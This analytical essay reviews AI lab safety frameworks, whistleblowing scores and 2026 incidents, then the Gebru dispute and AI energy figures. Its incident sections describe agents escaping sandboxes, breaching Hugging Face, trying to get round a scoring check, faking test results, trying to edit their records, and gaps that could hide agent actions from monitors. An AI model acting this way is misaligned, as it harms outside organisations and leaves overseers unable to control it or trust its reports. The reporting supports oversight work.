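Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026. It had previously promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. In practice, this meant it would pause if its safeguards fell behind, whatever other labs did. Under the new version, Anthropic promises only to consider a pause, and its decision depends partly on its competitors.

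The old pledge was already less firm than it sounded. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic wrote that if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then have had to acknowledge how much risk AI systems, including its own, posed and press the US government to act. Still, this exception constrained Anthropic more than a general freedom to decide would have, because the company had to invoke and explain it.

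Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, published a long defence of the change. Stelling and colleagues cite it for the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. For example, if a test result would force a company to stop work for a year, the staff who interpret it may be under great pressure to find that the model passed. A company that is free to continue can be more honest about the danger. Anthropic has also long argued that if only careful labs stop, careless ones will take the lead.

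One of the index's reviewers answered that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel wanted the company to restore a unilateral pledge. By June 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had said they supported having the option to pause, but only if well-resourced labs in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. No company has to stop first under those conditions, so each gives up very little by making the promise.

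Anthropic's argument about honesty is good, but it is a better reason to replace the pledge with an outside judge of the test results than to drop the pledge. Labs may still stop even with weaker wording. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 without any agreement from its rivals.

Anthropic explained its reasons in public, but Google DeepMind, according to Stelling and colleagues, gave no clear justification for several changes it made in September 2025. It replaced three named internal councils that had a role in safety decisions with an "appropriate governance function". It also removed a benchmark for AI that speeds up AI research, which had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. It can now consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework and dropped its promise to have outsiders test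 its safeguards. These companies may have had sound reasons, but without a record of them, outsiders can't tell whether the changes fixed mistakes or weakened commitments.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues compared the 12 frameworks with practice in aviation, nuclear power and banking, much the same industries that David Robinson thinks labs should learn from. They scored each framework on a seven-point scale from 0% to 100% against 65 criteria, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A firm promise ("we will") earned more than a vague one ("we may consider"). Two researchers scored the frameworks first, two more reviewed all the scores, and the study includes the reasons for each of the 780 scores.

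Anthropic, for example, scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in the four groups, and its average of 34% was the highest total. OpenAI followed with 33%, the median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. These scores are low, but the researchers deliberately set a standard that other industries took decades to reach. An imaginary company that had copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Companies could therefore close much of the gap by making promises that at least one competitor has already made.

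Scores for speak-up culture varied widely. Anthropic and G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. Google DeepMind and Meta scored zero. Seven of the 12 scored 10% or less, according to the study's table, although its text gives the number as eight. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, so G42's score deserves some caution.

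Speak-up culture hardly affects the total scores. It makes up a third of the culture score, which is a tenth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. A company that went from zero to a perfect score on speak-up culture would therefore gain less than one percentage point overall. The individual score is a much better guide than the ranking to whether staff can object safely.

The study also covers Anthropic's version 2.2, so its 34% does not reflect the loss of the pledge to pause.

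### The index and its marks for whistleblowing policies

The Future of Life Institute's index covers much more than frameworks. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI scored 2.28 out of 4.3, which the index lists as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

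The institute is not a neutral examiner, because its overall grades partly measure agreement with its own campaign. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and a lab can be open about its work and still disagree with that call. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The marks for whistleblowing policies are more useful, because the institute's staff checked each policy against 29 specific points.

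| Company | SaferAI: whole framework | SaferAI: speak-up culture | Index: whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 90% | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 25% | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 0% | 5.6 |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 4.7 |
| xAI | 16% | 75% | 1.0 |

The two sets of marks on speaking up differ so much because the researchers read different documents. SaferAI looked only at safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework has nothing on the subject, but the institute gave credit for Google's code of conduct and its answers to the survey. OpenAI lost marks with SaferAI because its framework has no promise to protect staff from retaliation. OpenAI makes that promise in a separate policy, and the institute gave it 10 out of 10 on that point. xAI made a broad promise in its framework, which satisfied SaferAI, but had told the institute little about how its system would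 work.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a full whistleblowing policy. This is some progress, since an earlier appeal, *Call on AI companies*, had complained that no major AI company published one. But all nine companies scored zero for checking, in the year after an investigation, that the whistleblower had not been punished. They also scored zero for measuring whether their systems worked, for example by tracking how long investigations took and how many whistleblowers suffered retaliation.

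Scores like these are good evidence of what a company has promised, what it left out and how its promises have changed, but they cannot show whether employees keep the promises, because the scorers never see inside the company. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for its commitment to report its risks to outsiders, although xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card. Conversely, a careful lab whose public document lacked detail would score badly. The institute admits that it must assume that official reports are truthful, and its reviewers thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had treated critics worse than their policies would suggest.

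A company can raise its score by rewriting a document, which is much easier than changing its practices. California's law on frontier labs now imposes fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, which gives labs a reason to keep their promises but also to promise less.

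## Whether labs followed their own rules: incidents and investigations

In 2022 Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times in June 2024 that the test had used an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft deployment safety board was supposed to review major new models before their public release, but Kokotajlo said it had not approved the test. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and it did nothing to stop a wider release.

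Microsoft at first denied this, but later told The New York Times that the test had included GPT-4 without the board's prior approval. So Kokotajlo was right on the main point, but the public learned of the test at least 17 months late, and only because a former employee spoke. Because Microsoft ran the test, the incident is better evidence that OpenAI failed to enforce a shared rule than that OpenAI broke one.

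GPT-4o's testing is a less clear case. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May 2024, and The Washington Post reported two months later that staff had squeezed the main safety tests into about a week to meet that date. OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test models before release. It did test GPT-4o, and its safety framework set no minimum time for testing, so it probably kept the literal terms of its promise. The company said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff. It published the system card in August, nearly three months after the launch, and rated the model below "High" for every danger. Those ratings may well have been correct, but the staff who did the tests knew the launch date before they knew the results. This is roughly what Krueger's first complaint, about decision-making, would look like in practice.

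### The breach of Hugging Face

By 2026 labs had to worry about what their own models did inside the company. In one case of a lab taking care, OpenAI suspended internal deployment of an unreleased model that could work on its own for long periods, after seeing problems with its behaviour, which it then described publicly. An employee quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* pointed out that OpenAI had taken down a well-loved system even though doing so set back its own research somewhat. Thezvi welcomed the decision but thought that a company which keeps patching one problem at a time is setting itself up for a serious failure later.

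In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. They were taking a test of hacking skill and were looking for material that would help them pass. OpenAI runs such tests in sealed environments and switches off some safeguards to measure a model's full capabilities. The agents were supposed to stay off the open internet and, in most tests, to work alone.

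OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the dates on which the company might have noticed that they were doing neither:

- On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents in an internal service that they used to install software. Others found such notes and wrote their own, and the service became a message board.
- By 26 May agents had reached the internet from an environment that should have prevented it. Around then a team at OpenAI saw both the message-board activity and some of the forbidden internet access.
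- On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test and found the agents using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the service out. The next day investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.
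- On 8 July agents set up a new message board and got back onto the internet. They were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

The advice of 27 June is the most damaging item on the list. It can be defended in part, since a hacking test will naturally set off security alarms and nobody outside OpenAI had yet been harmed. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because it came two days after the discovery that agents had taken control of a company system.

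OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly explains this. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. But one team had seen it in late May, and the staff who answered the June alert had found it again. OpenAI repaired the service without realising that the agents were working together. This looks like a failure to record information and pass it on, a problem that Krueger and almost nobody else had complained about. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

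Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's monitors raised another alert, about agents moving through its internal network. OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible for the break-in when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public on 21 July, only a day after it made the connection but eight weeks after its agents first got online without permission.

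The damage was limited. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content they had reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents gained nothing from the intrusion. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to get round a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not contain.

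OpenAI's report also concludes that the safeguards it uses on its products, which it had not applied to these tests, would have recognised the attack as unsafe. OpenAI therefore supervised customers' use of its models more closely than its own researchers' use. This is a direct example of Krueger's sixth concern, care in using the company's own technology.

The breach is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI enforces its policies, because its published framework mostly governs what the company must do before it releases a model. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the hacking, which shows how a lab can have a serious accident without breaking any public promise.

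### Other breaches, and how many went unreported

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest test dated from April, up to about three months before the disclosure. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that the Hugging Face case may have prompted Anthropic to look. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This makes it harder to blame such incidents on OpenAI's culture alone.

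In the most sensitive case, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to a legal complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint also mentions foreign government databases with sensitive health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. One of the Australian sites was reportedly a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI reportedly took months to tell the government.

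The delay could mean that OpenAI did not know what its agents had done, in which case its monitoring was poor, or that it knew and waited. Waiting would be considerably worse, because it would have kept a warning from the people responsible for protecting the records. OpenAI said in October that it had notified the organisations affected and published its findings.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it ran its tests. By the state's count, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators about more than 80.

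The larger number comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state, covers losses of control during testing, and does not mean 80 successful attacks. Many of the unreported incidents may have been trivial, but outsiders have had no way to judge that because OpenAI chose which ones to describe. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesperson replied that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out over something every major lab had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

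### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, carry out a separate investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to the opening of their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice. They talked to staff and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. They took no payment and stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

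The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. For anyone trying to supervise such systems, the most worrying finding is that agents tampered with the evidence. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, and agents also tried to edit the records of what they had done. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported some reassuring details. The investigators found the fakes they saw easy to spot, and they saw no successful change to the original records. The agents mostly aimed to fool the scoring program and seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people.

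However, OpenAI severely limited the investigation, restricting it to the agents' behaviour in the attack, and almost all the data covered 7 to 13 July. This left out the warnings in May and June, the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own network, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI had responded properly. The investigators also could not question the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, including for its own researchers.

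The investigators also had too much material to read and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Greenblatt later wrote that the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. According to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one of these AI analysts failed to point out that an agent had been plainly deceptive. A second, asked to check, suggested that the first might have been too harsh. The investigators did not think that either had lied, but using AI analysts is an awkward way to gather evidence about whether AI systems can be trusted.

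One commenter in that discussion compared the investigation to WilmerHale's inquiry into Altman's conduct after the board crisis. The comparison is unfair in at least one way, since METR and Redwood published 91 pages and WilmerHale's findings were never published in full. But it is partly fair about scope, because METR and Redwood focused on the agents' actions and hardly examined OpenAI's. Everything known about the decision of 27 June comes from OpenAI, which deserves credit for disclosing it, but nobody independent has publicly established who made it or why.

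The narrow scope had caused arguments inside the company. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says that Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher assigned to work with METR, warned that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI dismissed Korbak soon afterwards, and the two sides dispute why.

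METR and Redwood had much better access in a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and both researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reported their estimate that only 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring. They also found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked. METR also found new weaknesses at Anthropic in a similar three-week exercise earlier in the year.

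These results are some of the most useful evidence about how a lab supervises its own models, but the public has seen little of them. OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive material, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that, unlike in some earlier reviews, the two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more open.

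### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access close to that of an employee. By using internal systems and talking to staff, an embedded evaluator might learn whether staff ignored an alert, which an assessor who sees only the finished model cannot. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to taking in such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

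Both companies then had to negotiate terms. Reuters reported in October that the companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic partly relented, and announced its agreement with METR on 15 October (CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the day California sued it. Thezvi set out many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

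| Evaluator and host | Task and access | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, testing whether models work covertly against their developers | OpenAI approves which staff they talk to | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential details, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
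| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That one run; a wider study of monitoring awaits agreement | METR is due to report, on terms less fully described |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI selects | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studying the internal workings of models during training | Described only as "deep access" | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

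Anthropic's terms come much closer to the September promise. They exclude model architecture, which is a real gap because a model's design affects whether people can follow its reasoning, but METR can tell readers when it disagrees with a redaction. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs permission to publish.

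OpenAI's terms give the four organisations much less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal chat (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In effect, such an employee could not privately report to Apollo that a manager had dismissed an alarming result. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

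OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It is right about the standards, and it published its terms in such detail voluntarily. Apollo can also say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often.

A more basic problem, which thezvi pointed out, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They examine the models and the tests, so an assessor could carry out all four perfectly without learning whether on-call staff now stop a test when an alert comes in.

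Few results have appeared so far. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, and SecureBio has published a pilot review of an earlier risk report. These reviews show that outsiders can comment publicly on a lab's claims about its own safety. They are weaker evidence of how embedding will work, since METR was already reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before it had anyone inside the company.

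### Whether staff had predicted this

Some people had publicly described the danger, and correctly identified where to look for it, well over a year before July 2026. William Saunders told the Senate in 2024 that weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let engineers bypass its access controls. He was worried about people stealing models, but agents later got past the company's internal controls too. In January 2025 METR published an article titled *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* made a similar case that year.

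Krueger's warning fits the Hugging Face breach closely, but it was so general that almost any accident with an internal model would have fitted it. The best-known statements of autumn 2026 don't count as predictions either. Jacob Coxon said the METR report had helped to alarm him, and David Robinson cited the incidents as evidence. Robinson wrote, as Constantin reported, that OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed", but he was explaining something that had already happened. He may be right about the cause, but confirming his theory would take evidence other than the breach that prompted it.

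OpenAI wrote that some of the early signs could have led to an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". That seems fair for 12 May, when one agent among a great many left a note asking for a missing file. It is a poor description of 27 June and 5 July, when staff had the evidence and decided to carry on.

OpenAI had already tightened its security before what allegedly happened on 20 September, so it cannot use hindsight as an excuse. According to California's complaint, an agent in a training run got out of its sealed environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors noticed within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before a person stepped in.

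## Inequality, rights and the environment: disputes over research and products

Harm to equality, rights and the environment, the last item on Krueger's list, rarely triggers a security alert. Staff who raise it usually base their case on published research or on the terms of a product or contract. The best-documented case is at Google, where a dispute over an academic paper led to the departure of both leaders of its Ethical AI team in the winter of 2020–21.

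### What the "Stochastic Parrots" paper argued

Timnit Gebru led the team with Margaret Mitchell. Before joining Google, she had helped show that commercial software for guessing gender from faces worked almost perfectly on white men and often failed on Black women. In September 2020 she began a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, about large language models, the technology that now runs chatbots. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gathered existing evidence that developers were building ever larger models without weighing the drawbacks. "Stochastic parrot" was their name for a program that strings words together by probability, without reference to their meaning.

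They argue that models pick up bias from the text they are trained on. Some groups write much more of the web than others, and developers then narrow the selection further. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67% of Reddit's American users in a 2016 survey were men. The makers of another dataset dropped every page containing any of about 400 banned words, mostly related to sex, which would also have removed some pages written by and for gay and transgender people. A model trained on such text repeats its prejudices, and people who publish the model's output add more prejudiced text to the web.

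Developers could correct some of this if they knew what their datasets contained, but the datasets had grown too large to document after they were collected. Bender and colleagues called this "documentation debt" and proposed that developers collect only as much text as they can document. Krueger's complaint about documentation four years later was probably about internal decisions, but the reasoning is similar.

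The paper's argument about power is based on the cost of computing. One study had estimated that a very small improvement in English-to-German translation cost $150,000 in computing. Only rich organisations can pay for many such improvements, so they choose which languages and problems get attention. Meanwhile, climate change does the most damage to people who get little from the technology. The paper's example was the Maldives, which is threatened by rising seas and whose language, Dhivehi, had no comparable model.

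The best-known energy figure is a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about what 57 average people cause in a year at five tonnes each. But that procedure was an architecture search, in which a computer tries many designs for a model, and most developers never run one. Their estimate for training BERT, the model Google used in its search engine, was about 0.65 tonnes. That is nearly as much as a return flight between New York and San Francisco, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

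### Google's objections

In November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it, and gave her about a week. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that Kacholia gave Gebru's manager a list of criticisms of the paper, which he could read aloud to Gebru but not send her. According to Gebru, the unnamed critics found the paper too bleak and claimed that Google had engineered its own language models to avoid the problems the paper described.

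Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, gave staff a fuller explanation in an email, which appears in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the team had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, though Google required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased.

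The complaint about timing is hard to assess. Gebru had told Dean about the paper in October, and he replied that he would learn from reading it. She wrote that she had warned the public relations staff before she started the paper and had sent it to more than 30 researchers. Dean's email acknowledges that somebody at Google then approved it for submission. If the approval came too quickly, whoever gave it was partly at fault. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of their literature review.

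Dean had a better case on energy than his critics allowed. In April 2021, he and other researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, published *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, which put the architecture search's actual emissions at 3.2 tonnes. Strubell's team lacked access to Google's data and assumed that the search used full-sized models, when it used small ones on efficient hardware. Their widely cited estimate was therefore nearly 90 times too high. But the paper also estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes, so Bender and colleagues were right that large models' emissions had become substantial, even though they had picked a bad example.

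MIT Technology Review found that the draft did mention work on measuring bias, and argued that such efforts were not enough. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Dean's objections explain why Google might have wanted changes, but not why it insisted on withdrawal. Authors can fix missing citations in an afternoon, and Gebru had written six pages asking how she might revise.

### How Gebru and Mitchell left

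On 1 December Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once she had time to prepare her team. The same day she emailed an internal group for women, accusing Google of silencing marginalised people and telling the group's members to stop writing diversity documents because nothing came of them.

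Kacholia replied the next day that Google could not agree and that Gebru's employment should end sooner than she had proposed. Kacholia added that parts of the group email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Google has always maintained that Gebru resigned. According to Information Age, Gebru posted that she had not resigned and that she had "asked for simple conditions first".

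Both sides describe the same emails, and the facts don't perfectly fit either a resignation or a dismissal. Gebru threatened to resign, but she gave no date and expected to negotiate one after her holiday. Google picked the date and cut off her account. Kacholia also cited misconduct, which is a reason to dismiss someone and is irrelevant to accepting a resignation. On balance, this looks much more like a dismissal, with Google using her threat to resign as the occasion.

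Google's motive is less clear. Some staff thought it was protecting a profitable technology, and one who had experience of the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war with teams that worked more closely with product managers. Gebru had also clashed with managers for two years over the treatment of women and Black staff, and one colleague called her behaviour "very far outside the norm". Any of these could have caused an ordinary dispute over a paper to end in her departure.

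Mitchell's case is different because Google openly dismissed her. She believed that racism and sexism played a part in Gebru's removal, and wrote a program to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her on 20 January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, saying that she had broken its code of conduct and copied confidential business documents out of the company. Her lawyers said Google dismissed her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Both statements may be true, since an employee who collects evidence of discrimination from her work email can easily break a security rule. The public can't tell whether Google would have dismissed someone else for the same thing. When the paper came out that March, it listed Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

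### What Google changed

More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, promised to review Gebru's departure, as reported in The Hill's *Google CEO says company will review disputed dismissal of top AI researcher*. Google completed the review but did not publish its findings. Dean apologised for how he had handled the matter, and the company said it would grade executives partly on diversity goals and hire more human resources staff, according to NDTV. It also put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak.

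Gebru had wanted to know who judged a paper and on what grounds, but Google's changes to research review instead gave lawyers and product teams more say over research on sensitive or commercial topics. Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained that company lawyers had altered his paper on language models to play down the problems and remove references to Google's technology.

Samy Bengio, who managed both women, left Google for Apple, and the conference that published the paper dropped Google as a sponsor. But AI labs still use the Ethical AI team's "model cards", short public reports on how well a model works and for whom. Mitchell, Gebru and seven others proposed the format in 2019, and labs now use it to report on the risk of biological weapons.

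### Energy per prompt and emissions per company

Companies now disclose more about energy than they did in 2020, though they choose what to count. In August 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and about a quarter of a millilitre of water, and emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. Google's figures included idle machines and cooling, which some earlier estimates had ignored, and the company said that energy per prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. That June, Sam Altman had said that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, but he did not explain how OpenAI had calculated this.

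| What the estimate covers | Carbon dioxide equivalent |
|---|---|
| The architecture search, as Strubell's team estimated it in 2019 | 284 tonnes |
| The same search, as the Google and Berkeley researchers corrected it in 2021 | 3.2 tonnes |
| Training GPT-3, from the same 2021 paper | 552 tonnes |
| Training Mistral Large 2 and running it for 18 months, by the French company Mistral's own estimate | 20,400 tonnes |
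| One median text prompt to Gemini | 0.03 grams |
| Google as a whole in 2024, by its own accounting | 11.5 million tonnes |

By Google's figure, someone who sent 50 prompts a day would cause about half a kilogram of emissions in a year, a trivial share of the average person's five tonnes. This is a fair answer to people who feel guilty about using a chatbot, but a poor one to Bender and colleagues, who were concerned with total emissions.

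The per-prompt figure omits training, which was all that Strubell's estimate covered. It also covers only text prompts in one app, so it excludes video, images and the AI answers in Google's search results. Because it is a median, it does not show how much energy the heaviest uses take. If 99 people each ask a short question that uses 0.24 watt-hours and one person runs a research task that uses 100 watt-hours, the median is still 0.24, but the average is about 1.24, roughly five times as high.

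Google's accounting also affects the result. The carbon figure gives Google credit for the clean electricity it buys under contract. The same prompt on the average American grid would emit roughly 0.09 grams. The water figure leaves out the water that power stations use to generate the electricity. Residents of a dry county could not work out from a national average how much water a new data centre will take from their supply.

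Google reported in 2025 that its data centres had used 27% more electricity in 2024 than the year before, and that its emissions were 51% above their 2019 level. Microsoft reported the same year that its emissions had risen 23% since 2020. Neither company separated AI from its other operations, and Google left some supply-chain emissions out of its total. These figures still support the general concern in the paper better than the paper's own example did, because they show total energy use rising while each task took less energy.

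OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published comparable company-wide reports. A 2023 California law requires large companies that do business in the state to report emissions from their own operations and purchased electricity starting in 2026, and from their suppliers starting in 2027. The supplier requirement matters more for a lab that rents most of its computers.

### What OpenAI's economists could publish

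Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI who studied AI's effects on work, left the company in September 2025. In a parting message to colleagues, reported by WIRED that December, he wrote that the economic research team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about harms such as job losses.

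OpenAI replied that the team did rigorous work that helped the public understand how people used AI and where it might cause disruption. It also pointed out that it had hired its first chief economist and widened the scope of his work. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had answered Cunningham internally, telling staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that because it also released AI into the world, it had to build solutions as well as publish research on the problems.

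Kwon's position is reasonable for a company as a whole, but it doesn't settle what the company should do with an unwelcome finding that has no solution yet. A list of papers that OpenAI had shelved would easily prove the charge, but neither Cunningham nor WIRED's sources published one. OpenAI has released uncomfortable research before. In 2023 its staff, including Pamela Mishkin, estimated that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. OpenAI could plausibly have changed its policy after that, and Cunningham was well placed to notice, but outsiders cannot measure the change.

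His complaint closely resembles the one at Google. At both companies, researchers studied the harms of their employer's main product and needed its permission to publish. Managers have less reason to hold back favorable findings than unfavorable ones, so the favorable ones warrant more caution.

### Private conversations and copyrighted work

Zoë Hitzig, an economist and poet, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained her resignation in The New York Times, writing that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts, partly because they believed it had no other agenda. She said these conversations had created "an archive of human candor that has no precedent", and that advertisers who could draw on it might manipulate users in ways nobody yet understands.

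Hitzig accepted that AI is expensive to run and did not think advertising was wrong in itself. OpenAI had promised to label advertisements, keep them separate from answers and never sell conversations to advertisers. She expected it to follow these rules at first, but feared that once it depended on the revenue, it would have a strong incentive to loosen them, as she thought Facebook had done with its early promises on privacy. She proposed alternatives, including a surcharge on business customers to pay for free access, and an independent body with binding power over the use of personal data.

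This is a forecast about incentives, so OpenAI's good behaviour in the first year would not refute it. Unlike most staff critics, she named the product, the mechanism and several remedies. Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT. OpenAI and Beiermeister dispute the reasons for the dismissal.

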